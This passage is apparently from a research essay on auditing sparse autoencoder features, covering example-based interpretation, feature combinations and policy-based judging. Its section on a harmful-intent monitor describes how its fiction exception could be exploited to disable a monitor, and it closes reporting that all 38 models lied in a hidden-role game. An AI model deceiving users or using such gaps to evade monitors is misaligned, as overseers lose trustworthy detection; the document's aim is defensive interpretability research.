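The hardest case for labels is a concept that people have no word for, and the best evidence on this case comes from chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Hewitt and colleagues use this experiment in their argument for new words.

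Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared its internal activity along the continuation it preferred, **z**⁺, with its activity along a worse one, **z**⁻. They looked for a direction **v** that satisfied

$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}^+_t \geq \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}^-_t \ \text{ for all } t \leq T$$

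Here *t* counts the moves up to a depth *T*. The preferred continuation has to score at least as high along **v** as the worse one at every step. The quantity being minimised is the sum of the absolute values of **v**'s entries, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.)

Schut and colleagues kept a direction only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and only if it was teachable. They tested teachability by showing another AI agent positions that exemplified the concept and measuring whether the agent got better at playing such positions.

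Four top grandmasters then took part in a study with three phases. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores were as follows:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Schut and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 journal version that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. One involves manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. In the position that illustrates it, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would press on with the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes a long time and gives Black a chance to respond, but it is the only way to keep the advantage. A grandmaster couldn't learn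 from the label "manoeuvre across the board" when to do this.

This is probably the best evidence that examples can convey something a short label cannot, but the numbers are small. Each grandmaster had between 36 and 48 puzzles in total. If the phases were equally long, the four grandmasters improved by five, three, two and one puzzles, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. Practice, luck or easier puzzles at the end could explain some of the improvement.

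The grandmasters also had advantages that an auditor lacks. They had decades of chess knowledge, and the teachability filter had already removed concepts that examples conveyed badly. Each example also came with the correct moves, whereas a passage that activates a feature comes with no explanation of what the model did with it. Nobody applies such a filter to a dictionary before giving its top examples to an auditor, though it would be worth trying.

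### One neuron, several apparent meanings

An older experiment shows that a set of examples can be convincing but predict almost nothing about other text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave sentences from four collections to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in its last layer.

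For neuron 221, the top examples from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top examples for the same neuron began with dates and described historical events, and in a collection of novels they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had learned about the neuron from only one of these sets would have made poor predictions about the other two.

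Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Across the four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also ran a control, using directions through BERT's activity that they had chosen at random. Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it consisted of top examples or of sentences drawn at random. Both found a pattern in:

- 80% of the sets for 25 neurons;
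- 82% of the sets for 33 random directions;
- 14% of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences.

Top examples from a random direction looked as meaningful as top examples from a real neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest in any direction often have something in common. In the same way, the ten northernmost residents of one country might all be fishermen, and those of another all miners, though north has nothing to do with either job. Each of the four collections occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the furthest sentences in a given direction change with the collection.

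Some annotators were also much readier than others to see patterns. One found 23 in 40 sets, while another found 40 in 25.

BERT did have some directions with a more stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but it held in all four collections for only 1.9%.

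These neurons came from an early language model and had one activation per sentence, so we shouldn't assume that features change their apparent meaning as often as neuron 221 did. But the control still matters, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats it as a warning that top examples can suggest a description even for a random direction. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar, more recent result, in which sparse autoencoders got similar interpretability scores whether they were trained on randomly initialised language models or real ones. A randomly initialised model has learned nothing, so its features can't represent anything learned about deception.

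This also limits what we can conclude from the intruder task. Paulo and Belrose took all their passages from the text they had used to train the sparse autoencoders, so a high score means that the examples predict activations on more of the same text. An auditor with examples from web pages might want to know what the feature will do while a coding agent reads error logs, and they can't learn that from the score.

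### Similar texts on which the feature does not fire

A set of top examples includes only inputs where the feature fired, so it leaves out those the feature missed. The intruder task doesn't reveal these misses either. If a feature fired on an arbitrary half of all lies, a text about knitting would still be easy to spot as the intruder, and the feature could get a perfect score.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this problem. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it activates on texts similar to its examples. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini ten top examples and five passages from a sample that favoured stronger activations, and asked it for ten new texts of the same kind. Then they ran the new texts through the original model and counted how many activated the feature.

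The prompt contained no labels. In early trials, adding machine-written labels to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were vague or too general.

Tian and colleagues applied the method to a dictionary of about a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

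Chance doesn't explain this. If a feature really fired on 90% of similar texts, and the ten texts were independent, it would fire on five or fewer of them about once in 600 tries, so we would expect two or three such features out of 1,347.

Another possibility is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed human annotators a feature's examples next to one further text, without revealing its source. The annotators rated 79% of the 62 failed imitations "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real passages that activated the feature. So people could hardly tell the texts that activated the feature from those that didn't, and a careful reader of the examples would have wrongly predicted that the failed imitations would activate it.

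Tian and colleagues arrived at 6% of interpretable features after removing the features most likely to cause trouble, so the figure may understate the problem. They required each feature to have at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, which excludes rare features, presumably including any for planning sabotage. They also cut each example down to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, and dropped any feature that fired on fewer than 90% of its shortened examples. Of the 10,000 features they sampled from this dictionary, 2,061 remained.

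Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features, compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000. This is awkward for an audit, because a developer who wants to catch rare and specific kinds of misbehaviour will tend to want a large dictionary.

One known cause is feature absorption. A general feature for mathematics may fail to fire on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead. Using one feature instead of two helps keep the activations sparse. *DECODE* describes a messier version, incoherent splitting, in which two features might each fire on an arbitrary share of mathematical terms. Each feature looks sensible on its own, so someone would notice the problem only by comparing their examples.

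An auditor may therefore need to look at related features together. If one deception feature doesn't activate on a lie, another may. Tian and colleagues suggest studying whether groups of features cover a concept better than single features do. But the examples for one feature don't show which other features belong in the group.

### Coffee and coffins

Features also fire on inputs a reader wouldn't expect. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines features from Llama 3.1 8B that have machine-written labels. One, labeled "references to coffee", fires on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin". It seems to track the letters "coff" rather than the drink. The feature also affects whether the model writes "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead.

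The paper has several cases of this kind:

- A feature for the word "Morocco" also fires on "morsel" and "morals".
- A feature for exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fires on a photographer's choice of exposure.
- A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fires on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself.
- A feature for words related to coffee fires on "frappuccino" and "arabica" but on none of the other coffee terms that the researchers tried.

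The researchers chose these cases to illustrate problems and also found features that behaved as their labels suggest, so we can't tell from these cases how common such errors are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are concerning in a method meant for safety-critical use.

These failures may come from the labels rather than the examples. Raw passages might well have helped with the drinks feature, because a reader could notice that the marks tend to follow "cup of" or "drank". They would probably have helped less with the coffee feature. People write about coffee much more often than about coffins, so an ordinary sample could easily contain twenty passages about coffee and none about funerals. If the marks covered only "coff", an attentive reader might get suspicious but would still need to try "coffin" to find out.

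### What an auditor should ask for

A list of top examples is a poor basis for predictions, even when every passage on it is accurate. An auditor should ask for a set that includes near misses and covers several sources of text and the whole range of relevant activation strengths.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. For an audit, at least one source should resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. For a coding agent, that means code, logs and long records of its own work, as well as web pages. Some passages should be long, because Tian and colleagues found that many of the features they examined stopped firing on shortened examples. An excerpt of 21 tokens may leave out the text that made a feature fire.

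The set should show strong, middling and weak activations in separate groups, with their strengths, so that the reader can see whether and where the apparent meaning changes. The weakest activations may be mostly noise that confuses readers, but whether that matters depends on how the developer uses the feature. If a monitor raises an alarm only above a certain strength, the examples can come from above that threshold. If it raises an alarm whenever the feature fires, the weak examples help show what will trigger it.

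Near misses do something that no number of firing examples can do. "This feature fires on everything" is consistent with any collection of passages on which it fires, so only a passage on which it doesn't fire can rule that out. The four invented passages about the car, the invoice, the tanks and the hoverfly left open whether the feature also fires on a wax apple or an actor. Here are some more invented results:

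> Fires: The guest had bitten into the wax apple before anyone could warn him.
>
> Does not fire: The actor playing Hamlet had a cold all week.
>
> Does not fire: She said the train left at six, but she had misread the timetable.

The wax apple counts against "lying" as the description, since nobody told the guest anything. The actor counts against "one thing passing for another", at least in its widest sense, and the timetable rules out false statements in general. A reader may still have no short phrase for the category, but they can now make a better guess about whether a forged painting or an honest mistake in a tax return fits it.

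Auditors can find near misses in several ways. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 passages per feature on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction fires. Collecting these passages doesn't require knowing what either feature means. Of the new texts that Tian and colleagues generated, those that failed to activate a feature are also near misses by construction. An auditor can also write near misses by hand, which for a supposed deception feature might include jokes, fiction, honest errors and polite refusals to share a secret. The auditor can use the label "deception" to think of these tests without including it in the final set.

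All this would be far too much work for millions of features, but it is more realistic for the few dozen that a safety argument relies on.

The auditor should also ask how well a reader can use the set. The developer can hold back some passages, ideally from documents that supplied none of the examples, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does when it tests labels. A reader who has seen only the example set then predicts whether the feature will fire on each passage. The results should list errors separately for strong activations, weak activations, near misses and unrelated text, since a good score on unrelated text can hide a terrible one on near misses. The results should also identify the reader, because a set that works well for an experienced researcher may be almost useless to a small model applying it automatically. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, barely beat chance in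 the intruder task.

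## Naming a feature and combining it with others

An auditor who can predict where a feature will fire may still need to make a claim about it, such as "Feature 4127 does not encode deception". The number identifies one feature exactly if the auditor also names the dictionary and the model version. The auditor could instead write "the feature that fires on all the passages in Appendix B". This description works only if a single feature fires on all of them, and hundreds of features can be active on one token. Either way, the auditor can identify the feature without knowing what it represents.

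But identifying a feature doesn't tell the reader anything about it. In *Philosophical Investigations*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein compares naming a thing to putting a piece on a chessboard, which prepares for a move but isn't one. Here the move is the predicate "does not encode deception", which is much harder to replace with examples than the feature's name is.

### What pointing leaves open

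An author could avoid the word "deception" by collecting 50 passages in a file called D and writing, "Feature 4127 does not encode what the passages in file D show."

Wittgenstein describes someone who defines the number two by pointing at two nuts and saying "That is called 'two'". The definition is perfectly exact, but a learner might think "two" is the name of that particular group of nuts. Fifty passages leave even more room for misunderstanding, because they might all involve lying, secrecy, money and conversations between two people. Two people could read file D and disagree about feature 4127 because one thinks the file shows lying and the other thinks it shows secrecy.

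We can reduce the ambiguity by adding a word for the kind of thing we mean, as in "This number is called 'two'". An author could refer to "the topic of these passages", "the letters in these passages" or "what the speaker is doing in these passages". For the feature that fires on both "coffee" and "coffin", the word "letters" would have prevented most of the confusion. Such a word is a much weaker description than a label, but readers still have to understand it, as they would a label.

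Pointing works better with people who already know what to look for. If we show someone a chess king and say "This is the king", they learn how to use the piece only if they already know the rules, or at least know what a piece in a game is. An interpretability researcher who has read hundreds of example sets has similar background knowledge, but a regulator reading their first safety case probably doesn't.

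The author could go further and make file D the standard, so that "deception" means whatever those 50 passages show. Wittgenstein discusses the standard metre in Paris, which once defined the unit. He writes that one can say neither that it is one metre long nor that it isn't, because of its special role in measuring. He also imagines a colour sample kept in Paris to define "sepia". If file D had this role, nobody could sensibly ask whether its passages were really deceptive. But an auditor may need to ask that. If one passage turns out to describe an honest mistake about a train timetable, the auditor will want to remove it because it doesn't fit what "deception" meant before the file existed.

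Philosophers disagree about the remark on the metre. Pollock (2004), in *Wittgenstein on The Standard Metre*, reports Saul Kripke's view that the stick is obviously a metre long, although it could have been a different length. *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre* (2023) argues that Wittgenstein doesn't affirm the remark. The problem with file D remains whoever is right, because we can't find an error in a measuring stick by comparing it with itself.

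### The parrot that says "red"

The author may need to state what the passages have in common, even if readers can sort new passages correctly without being told. The philosopher Robert Brandom gives a reason in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*. A parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees red things may sort them as well as a person does. Even a piece of iron sorts its surroundings reliably, by rusting in some and not in others. Following the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, Brandom argues that the person differs from the parrot in what they can do with the sentence. The person, unlike the parrot, knows that "That's red" rules out "That's green", follows from "That's scarlet" and implies "That's coloured".

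The parrot example applies to the auditor rather than the feature, which doesn't need to understand anything. An auditor who has learned from examples to predict when feature 4127 fires, and knows nothing else about it, is like the parrot. An auditor told that a reply deceived a user can infer that it wasn't an honest mistake and that a rule against deceiving users applies. The auditor can't infer either from "feature 4127 fired" alone.

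One reply is that reliable sorting already supports some inferences. If the feature fired on one passage, we can predict that it will fire on a very similar one. If the monitor ends a session whenever the feature fires, we can infer from its firing that the session will end. An auditor with records for many features can also look for relations between them. For example, feature 4127 might never fire together with feature 5208, much as nothing is red and green all over, or it might fire whenever feature 600 does, much as everything scarlet is red.

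This reply is stronger than it may look, because Brandom doesn't restrict the relevant inferences to logic. He says that inferences like the one from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon" also give concepts their content. An auditor who knows thousands of connections between features therefore has much more than the parrot. But all these connections are to other features or to the monitor, and the safety case needs a connection to a misled user. As with defections, people would have to decide which transcripts were misleading before testing could establish that connection.

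In *Having Concepts* (2004), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs as such. He rejects the idea that having a concept consists in sorting, inferring or both. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, someone can think about Granny's favourite animals without thinking about dogs as such, though they are the same animals. Similarly, a feature could fire on exactly the deceptive passages in a sample because it tracks something else they happen to share.

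Fodor also asks which inferences a person must accept to have a concept. If they must accept all of them, no two people share a concept, because practically everybody has some eccentric beliefs about practically everything. If they need to accept only some, we need a principled way to choose which, and he doubts that there is one.

A developer and an auditor could agree that feature 4127 encodes deception but disagree about whether it should fire when the model politely refuses to reveal a secret. They can deal with this disagreement without a theory of concepts. A set of examples doesn't list the inferences that the safety case relies on, but the safety case's author can write them down, and the auditor can then challenge them one at a time.

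### Pets, fish and pet fish

Words also combine easily. Anyone who understands "purple apple" and "red ball" can understand "red apple" and "purple ball" without seeing examples of either. The meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together, a property philosophers call compositionality.

Example sets don't obviously have this property, and psychologists have already disputed a similar idea. According to prototype theory, a concept is a summary of what its members are typically like. The prototype of an apple includes being red, round and sweet. The theory explains why people recognise a sparrow as a bird faster than they do a penguin. But Osherson and Smith (1981) objected in *On the adequacy of prototype theory as a theory of concepts* that a guppy is an excellent example of a pet fish, even though it is not an especially typical pet or an especially typical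 fish.

They were criticising a version of the theory that used fuzzy set theory, in which things belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. The usual rule for "and" takes the lower of the two degrees:

$$c_{\text{pet fish}}(x) = \min\big(c_{\text{pet}}(x),\, c_{\text{fish}}(x)\big)$$

If a guppy scores 0.70 as a pet and 0.80 as a fish, the rule gives it 0.70 as a pet fish, but its score should be higher than both. Combining lists of top examples has the same problem. The best pets might be dogs and cats, and the best fish might be trout and salmon. The guppy is on neither list, so combining them can't produce it.

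Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red herring and the pet fish*, make the general objection that concepts can't be prototypes or exemplars (remembered examples). They argue that concepts have to be compositional because people can form endlessly many new ones, and that prototypes and exemplars aren't compositional.

Defenders of prototypes have several replies. Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, argue that many of the problems come from fuzzy set theory rather than from prototypes. *Combining Prototypes* offers a different way to combine an adjective with a noun. Del Pinal (2015), in *The Semantic Architecture of the Faculty of Language*, describes how this model forms "purple apple" by setting the colour dimension of the apple prototype to purple and giving that dimension more weight. The rest of the prototype stays the same, so a purple apple is still round.

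The model does not easily explain properties that appear only in the combination. In one experiment that Del Pinal discusses, people listed spiked tyres as typical of an "arctic bicycle", though not of bicycles or arctic things in general. Some prototype theorists therefore allow general beliefs, such as beliefs about riding on ice, to affect the result. Del Pinal thinks this allows too much. He argues that prototypes can be strictly compositional if context only selects among the information already stored with each word.

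These replies don't help much with bare example sets, even if one of them is right about people. They rely on dimensions such as colour, on weights, or on general knowledge, and a list of passages contains none of these. Somebody would first have to work out the dimensions from the passages, which is most of the work of writing a label.

In "There Are No Recognitional Concepts", Fodor makes a related argument about the ability to recognise things, which is the ability that example sets are supposed to teach. Recanati (2002), in *The Fodorian Fallacy*, sets it out as follows:

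1. A property is essential to a concept only if it composes, which means that the concept has the property if and only if the complex concepts built from it also have it.
2. The ability to recognise instances doesn't compose. Someone may be able to recognise water but not a water tank, and if they can recognise both, the second ability doesn't come from the first.
3. So the ability to recognise water isn't essential to the concept of water.

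Recanati accepts the second step but thinks the argument confuses two kinds of inheritance. Nobody can have the concept of a water tank without the concept of water, so if the concept of water requires the ability to recognise water, the concept of a water tank does too. It doesn't also require the ability to recognise water tanks. *The notion of a recognitional concept and other confusions* (2010) also finds fallacies in Fodor's attack but still recommends giving up the notion of a recognitional concept.

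Recanati's reply seems right, but it only defends the view that some concepts depend on recognition. Both he and Fodor accept that learning to recognise two things separately doesn't teach us to recognise their combination. An auditor who has studied one example set for deception and another for fiction may therefore need a third for deception outside fiction. According to Recanati, a concept's reference, meaning what it applies to in the world, does compose. The nearest equivalent for a feature is a complete record of where it fires.

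### Two lists and a full record

Four passages are enough to show the difference between a record like this and a list of top examples. Suppose that features A and B have these activations:

| Passage | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | 9 | 7 |
| c2 | 8 | 9 |
| c3 | 6 | 0 |
| c4 | 0 | 8 |

The top two examples are c1 and c2 for A, and c2 and c4 for B. An auditor who wants an example of "A without B" might take A's list and cross out anything that is also on B's. That leaves c1, which is wrong, because B fires on c1 with a strength of 7. The full record gives the right answer:

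$$\{x : f_A(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ f_B(x) = 0\} = \{c3\}$$

No procedure that uses only the two lists can always find the right answer for "A without B", because the same lists are compatible with different correct answers. For example, if B's activation on c1 were 0 instead of 7, both lists would stay the same, but c1 would now be a correct example of "A without B".

"And" and "or" cause less trouble. For "and", the auditor picks the only passage on both lists, c2, which is correct, but misses c1. For "or", the auditor combines the lists to get c1, c2 and c4, which are all correct, but misses c3. "Without" is more dangerous because the auditor has to treat a passage's absence from B's list as evidence that B didn't fire.

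Showing B's activation next to each of A's examples would partly fix this problem and take little effort. The auditor would then see that B fires on both c1 and c2, so neither is an example of "A without B". They would know to look among A's weaker activations, where they would find c3.

A full record is also practical to store. With fewer than 300 active features per token, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, a record of 10 million tokens would contain fewer than 3 billion non-zero activations and, at eight bytes each, take up less than 24 gigabytes. It would be too long to read, but a computer could use it to answer questions about any combination of features.

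The answers would cover only the text in the record and would depend on what counts as active. If the auditor ignored activations of B below 7.5, c1 would count as "A without B" after all. The record also doesn't show what a combination means. The auditor can use it to find that c3 satisfies the condition, but a person still has to read c3 to find out whether it is worrying.

### Harmful plans outside fiction

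A developer might need this kind of combination. In Anthropic's safety case sketch, fictional villains might set off the alarm for harmful intent. Roger Grosse, who wrote the sketch, suggests combining features if no single one is a good enough sign of malign behaviour. For example, the alarm might go off when the feature for harmful intent is active and features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are inactive.

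Let A be the intent feature and B a feature for fictional attribution. Passage c1 could be a general in a novel planning a massacre, c2 Voldemort plotting, c3 a coding agent's note about switching off a monitor, and c4 a fictional detective thinking about lunch. The correct rule picks out the agent's note, but that note isn't among the top examples for either feature. Someone working from the two lists of top examples would pick out the general instead.

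This mistake is a risk for the people who design or review the rule, not for the monitor, which reads the activations directly. If these people see only top examples, they may never see a passage of the kind the rule is meant to catch.

Anyone who reads the two labels can also find a gap in the rule. Harmful intent that doesn't belong to a fictional character could belong to a bank robber in a newspaper report, the leaders of a historical coup or an angry user. The developer wants to detect the model's own plans, but neither label mentions the model.

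The two features also need different kinds of reliability. B causes a false alarm if it fails to fire on a story, but firing on a real plan is much worse because it suppresses the alarm. Using several features for fiction makes missed alarms more likely. If ten such features each fire on 2% of real plans, independently of one another, at least one will fire on about 18% of real plans and suppress the alarm.

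A user could also exploit the exception by asking for a story about an engineer who disables a monitor, then running the script that the engineer writes. The developer also has to decide over how much text a feature counts as "active" or "inactive". In a long story, B might fire on a villain's name and A on his plan 200 tokens later, so a rule applied to one token at a time raises a false alarm. But if the rule covers the whole session, one early mention of a fictional character could exempt everything that follows.

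### Logical formulas over labelled data

Researchers have used logical combinations to describe parts of neural networks for some time. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described individual neurons with formulas such as "(cat OR car) AND white". Their method starts from a dataset in which annotations show where each concept occurs. It turns the neuron's activations into a map of where the neuron is active and where it isn't, then looks for the formula whose own map overlaps most with the neuron's:

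$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the neuron is active and the formula is true}}{\text{area where at least one of these holds}}$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and a score of 1 means a perfect match. If a neuron is active on 100 pixels, a formula is true of 150, and 80 pixels are in both groups, the score is 80/170, or about 0.47.

With 1,000 concepts and three connectives, there are about nine billion ways to write a formula of three concepts, which is far too many to try. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each step and extends only those. This can miss the best formula if its first part scores badly alone. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this with a search for the formula that has the best possible overlap.

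The original method also used only a neuron's highest activations, so, like a list of top examples, it missed what the neuron responds to more weakly. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) instead divides the activations into several ranges and looks for formulas that describe each.

These methods let a program combine concepts and check the result against recorded activations without anyone choosing the wording of the final description, but the words come from labels already in the data. As *CoSy* (2024) notes, the method of Mu and Andreas needs images with segmentation masks, which mark the region that each concept occupies, and it applies mainly to neurons in one type of image network. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the human annotations with ones made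 by a model and lets users add or remove concepts. This saves a great deal of work, but the user still has to name the concepts for the model to find.

An auditor who wanted to describe a language model's feature with a formula such as "harmful plan AND NOT fiction" would need text annotated for both concepts. The program can apply "AND NOT" to the annotations, but a person or a model must first judge whether each passage contains a harmful plan and whether it is fiction.

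## Checking examples against a policy and adding up the verdicts

If a person or language model can judge whether a passage contains a harmful plan, an auditor may not need a formula or any other description of the feature. The auditor can ask that judge whether each example breaks a written rule, then report how often the answer is yes. Each answer is a verdict on one passage, not on the feature.

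### A rate without a label

Take a developer whose policy contains the clause "The model must not deceive users", and an auditor who wants to know what feature 4127 has to do with it. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a fixed body of text and record every passage on which the feature fires, and how strongly.
2. Sort these passages into bands by strength and pick some at random from each band.
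3. Add some passages picked at random from the whole body of text.
4. Show the judge one passage at a time with the clause, without revealing where the passage came from.
5. Record a yes or a no for each.

The feature's rate is then

$$R = \sum_b s_b \, v_b$$

where *s*_b is the share of the feature's firings that fall in band *b*, and *v*_b is the share of the sampled passages in that band that got a yes. With 25 passages per band, the (invented) results might look like this:

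| Band | Share of firings | Yes verdicts | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 70% | 1 of 25 | 2.8% |
| Lower middle | 20% | 3 of 25 | 2.4% |
| Upper middle | 8% | 10 of 25 | 3.2% |
| Strongest | 2% | 20 of 25 | 1.6% |

The weighted rate is 10%. An auditor who looked only at the strongest band would report 80%, and one who pooled all 100 verdicts without weighting them would report 34%. If the judge also flags 2% of the random passages, the feature's examples break the clause five times as often as text in general. The comparison matters because in a collection of spy novels the judge might flag 10% of the random passages too.

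The estimate is rough because each verdict in the weakest band represents 2.8% of all firings, so one changed answer there could move the rate from 10% to 12.8%. A changed answer in the strongest band would move it by less than 0.1 percentage points. With these numbers, the auditor would do better to take more than half of the 100 passages from the weakest band.

Like a list of top examples, a high rate doesn't show how much the feature misses. If the feature fires on one passage in a thousand, then in a million passages it fires on 1,000, of which about 100 break the clause. But if 2% of all passages break the clause, there are 20,000 of them, and the feature fires on only 0.5% of those. *Position* (2025) describes a test of labels that covers both what a feature fires on and what it misses. A language model annotates texts for a concept, and researchers measure how well its annotations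 agree with the feature's activations. The same test would work with a policy clause in place of the label.

### The words that remain

Nobody has described feature 4127, but the judge still has to interpret the word "deceive" in the clause. Judges might disagree about the birthday cake passage, for example, because it shows deception but involves neither a model nor a user.

Still, it is better to have the words in the policy than in the labels. The developer writes the clause once, before anyone has looked at the features, and anyone who reads it can point out ambiguities. A dictionary has thousands or millions of labels, and an error in one may affect only that feature and go unnoticed. The auditor can also keep the passages and collect new verdicts if the policy changes.

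The disadvantage is the number of verdicts required. At 100 passages per feature, a dictionary of 131,072 features needs 13 million verdicts for every clause. Judging labels takes only one question per feature, which is probably why researchers do it. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a paper on choosing training prompts, used machine-written labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash classified 11,470 features as "safety-related" from these labels, using a prompt that didn't define the term. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) also uses a language model to sort features by their Neuronpedia labels.

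The main method in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* scores features by their activations, not their labels. On a collection of safety prompts, it selected 54,390 features. Of the 8,718 features on the label-based list that fired on those prompts, it selected 7,509 (86%). These made up only 13.8% of its selections because it also selected about 47,000 features that weren't on the label-based list.

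The researchers also read the labels of the 50 highest-scoring features and marked 40 as safety-related. The 40 include features for women's health and reproductive rights, electoral processes, and personal responsibility, which another reader could easily have left out. One of the other ten has a label about pedicures and beauty treatments, which is strange to find near the top of a list drawn from safety prompts. It may fire on the letters "ped", which also begin "pedophilia", much as the coffee feature fired on "coffin". A judge could have checked this by reading the passages.

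### Ratings from activating passages

A real system that comes close to the label-free procedure is SAFER. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied reward models, which score a language model's responses during training so that it learns which ones people prefer. Their training data consisted of about 102,000 pairs of responses, each with one preferred and one rejected. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on a reward model's activity and gave each feature a contrast score:

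$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here *h*ᵢ⁺ is the feature's total activation on the preferred responses and *h*ᵢ⁻ is its total on the rejected ones. The constant *C* keeps features that rarely fire from getting extreme scores. If *C* is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 would score 0.4.

Shi and colleagues then used GPT-4o to rate the features with the largest scores in either direction. For each feature, they gave it tokens that activated the feature, their activation strengths and the surrounding text. The ratings ran from 1 (no safety relevance) to 5 (strongly safety-related). They kept only features rated 5, and used 32 of them. They also asked GPT-4o for a short explanation, but selected features by rating.

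To check the judge, Shi and colleagues gave 500 random features to both GPT-4o and human annotators. More than 80% of the features got identical scores from both, about 15% got scores one or two points apart, and none differed by more. This is raw agreement, and some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If both judges used all five scores equally often, chance agreement would be 20%, and an observed 80% would give a kappa of 0.75, which is good. If both gave 80% of the features the same score, say a 1, and spread the rest evenly, chance agreement would be 65% and kappa only 0.43. The truth is probably closer to the first case, because in a separate group of 100 random features GPT-4o's scores were fairly spread out.

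Taken together, the 32 features pick out safety-relevant data. Shi and colleagues used them to find the training pairs that most strongly favoured safe responses, swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on those pairs (5% of the data), and retrained the smaller of their two reward models. Its score on a safety benchmark fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score for ordinary chat rose slightly. When they swapped a random 5% instead, the safety score was 92.8.

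That doesn't show each verdict was right. The safety score fell even further when Shi and colleagues used 16 features (70.3) or 64 (65.7) instead of 32. Choosing data evidently doesn't require exactly the right features, but an auditor who wants to know about one particular feature needs the verdict on that feature to be right.

SAFER gives one rating per feature instead of one verdict per passage. If two of a feature's ten passages are alarming, one judge might rate the feature 2 and another 4, and nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the passages or about how to add up the verdicts. *Less is Enough* (2026) has the same drawback. It uses a language model to read only each feature's ten strongest passages, of at most 32 tokens each, and rate the feature's relevance to a task.

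The wording of the scale also matters. In SAFER, a 4 means "some safety concern" and a 3 means "moderate or unclear relevance", and the boundary between them isn't obvious. *Breaking the Block* (2025) rates something different, how consistent a feature's examples are, but its scale is easier to check because a second judge can count the exceptions. A 5 means a clear pattern with no exceptions, and a 4 allows one or two.

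### Passages about deception and models that deceive

Passages that describe deception are common in ordinary text such as novels, court reports and advice about phishing. A feature that fires on them could have a very high rate yet never fire when the model itself deceives someone.

SAFER's scale gives a 5 for "unsafe content or refusal", so a feature for insults and a feature for politely declining to insult people would both qualify. Shi and colleagues use the sign of the contrast score to tell safe features from unsafe ones, but this can be confusing. GPT-4o gave their top-ranked feature, number 1472, a 5 and described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet its contrast score is +0.59, which means it was more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. It may simply fire on the subject of harm, which a careful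 refusal also mentions.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested features on models that were actually lying. They adapted a party game in which one player is secretly the leader of the opposing side. They gave each model a made-up record of a game in progress, in which the model was that leader and the other players were demanding to know which side it was on. Admitting the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once.

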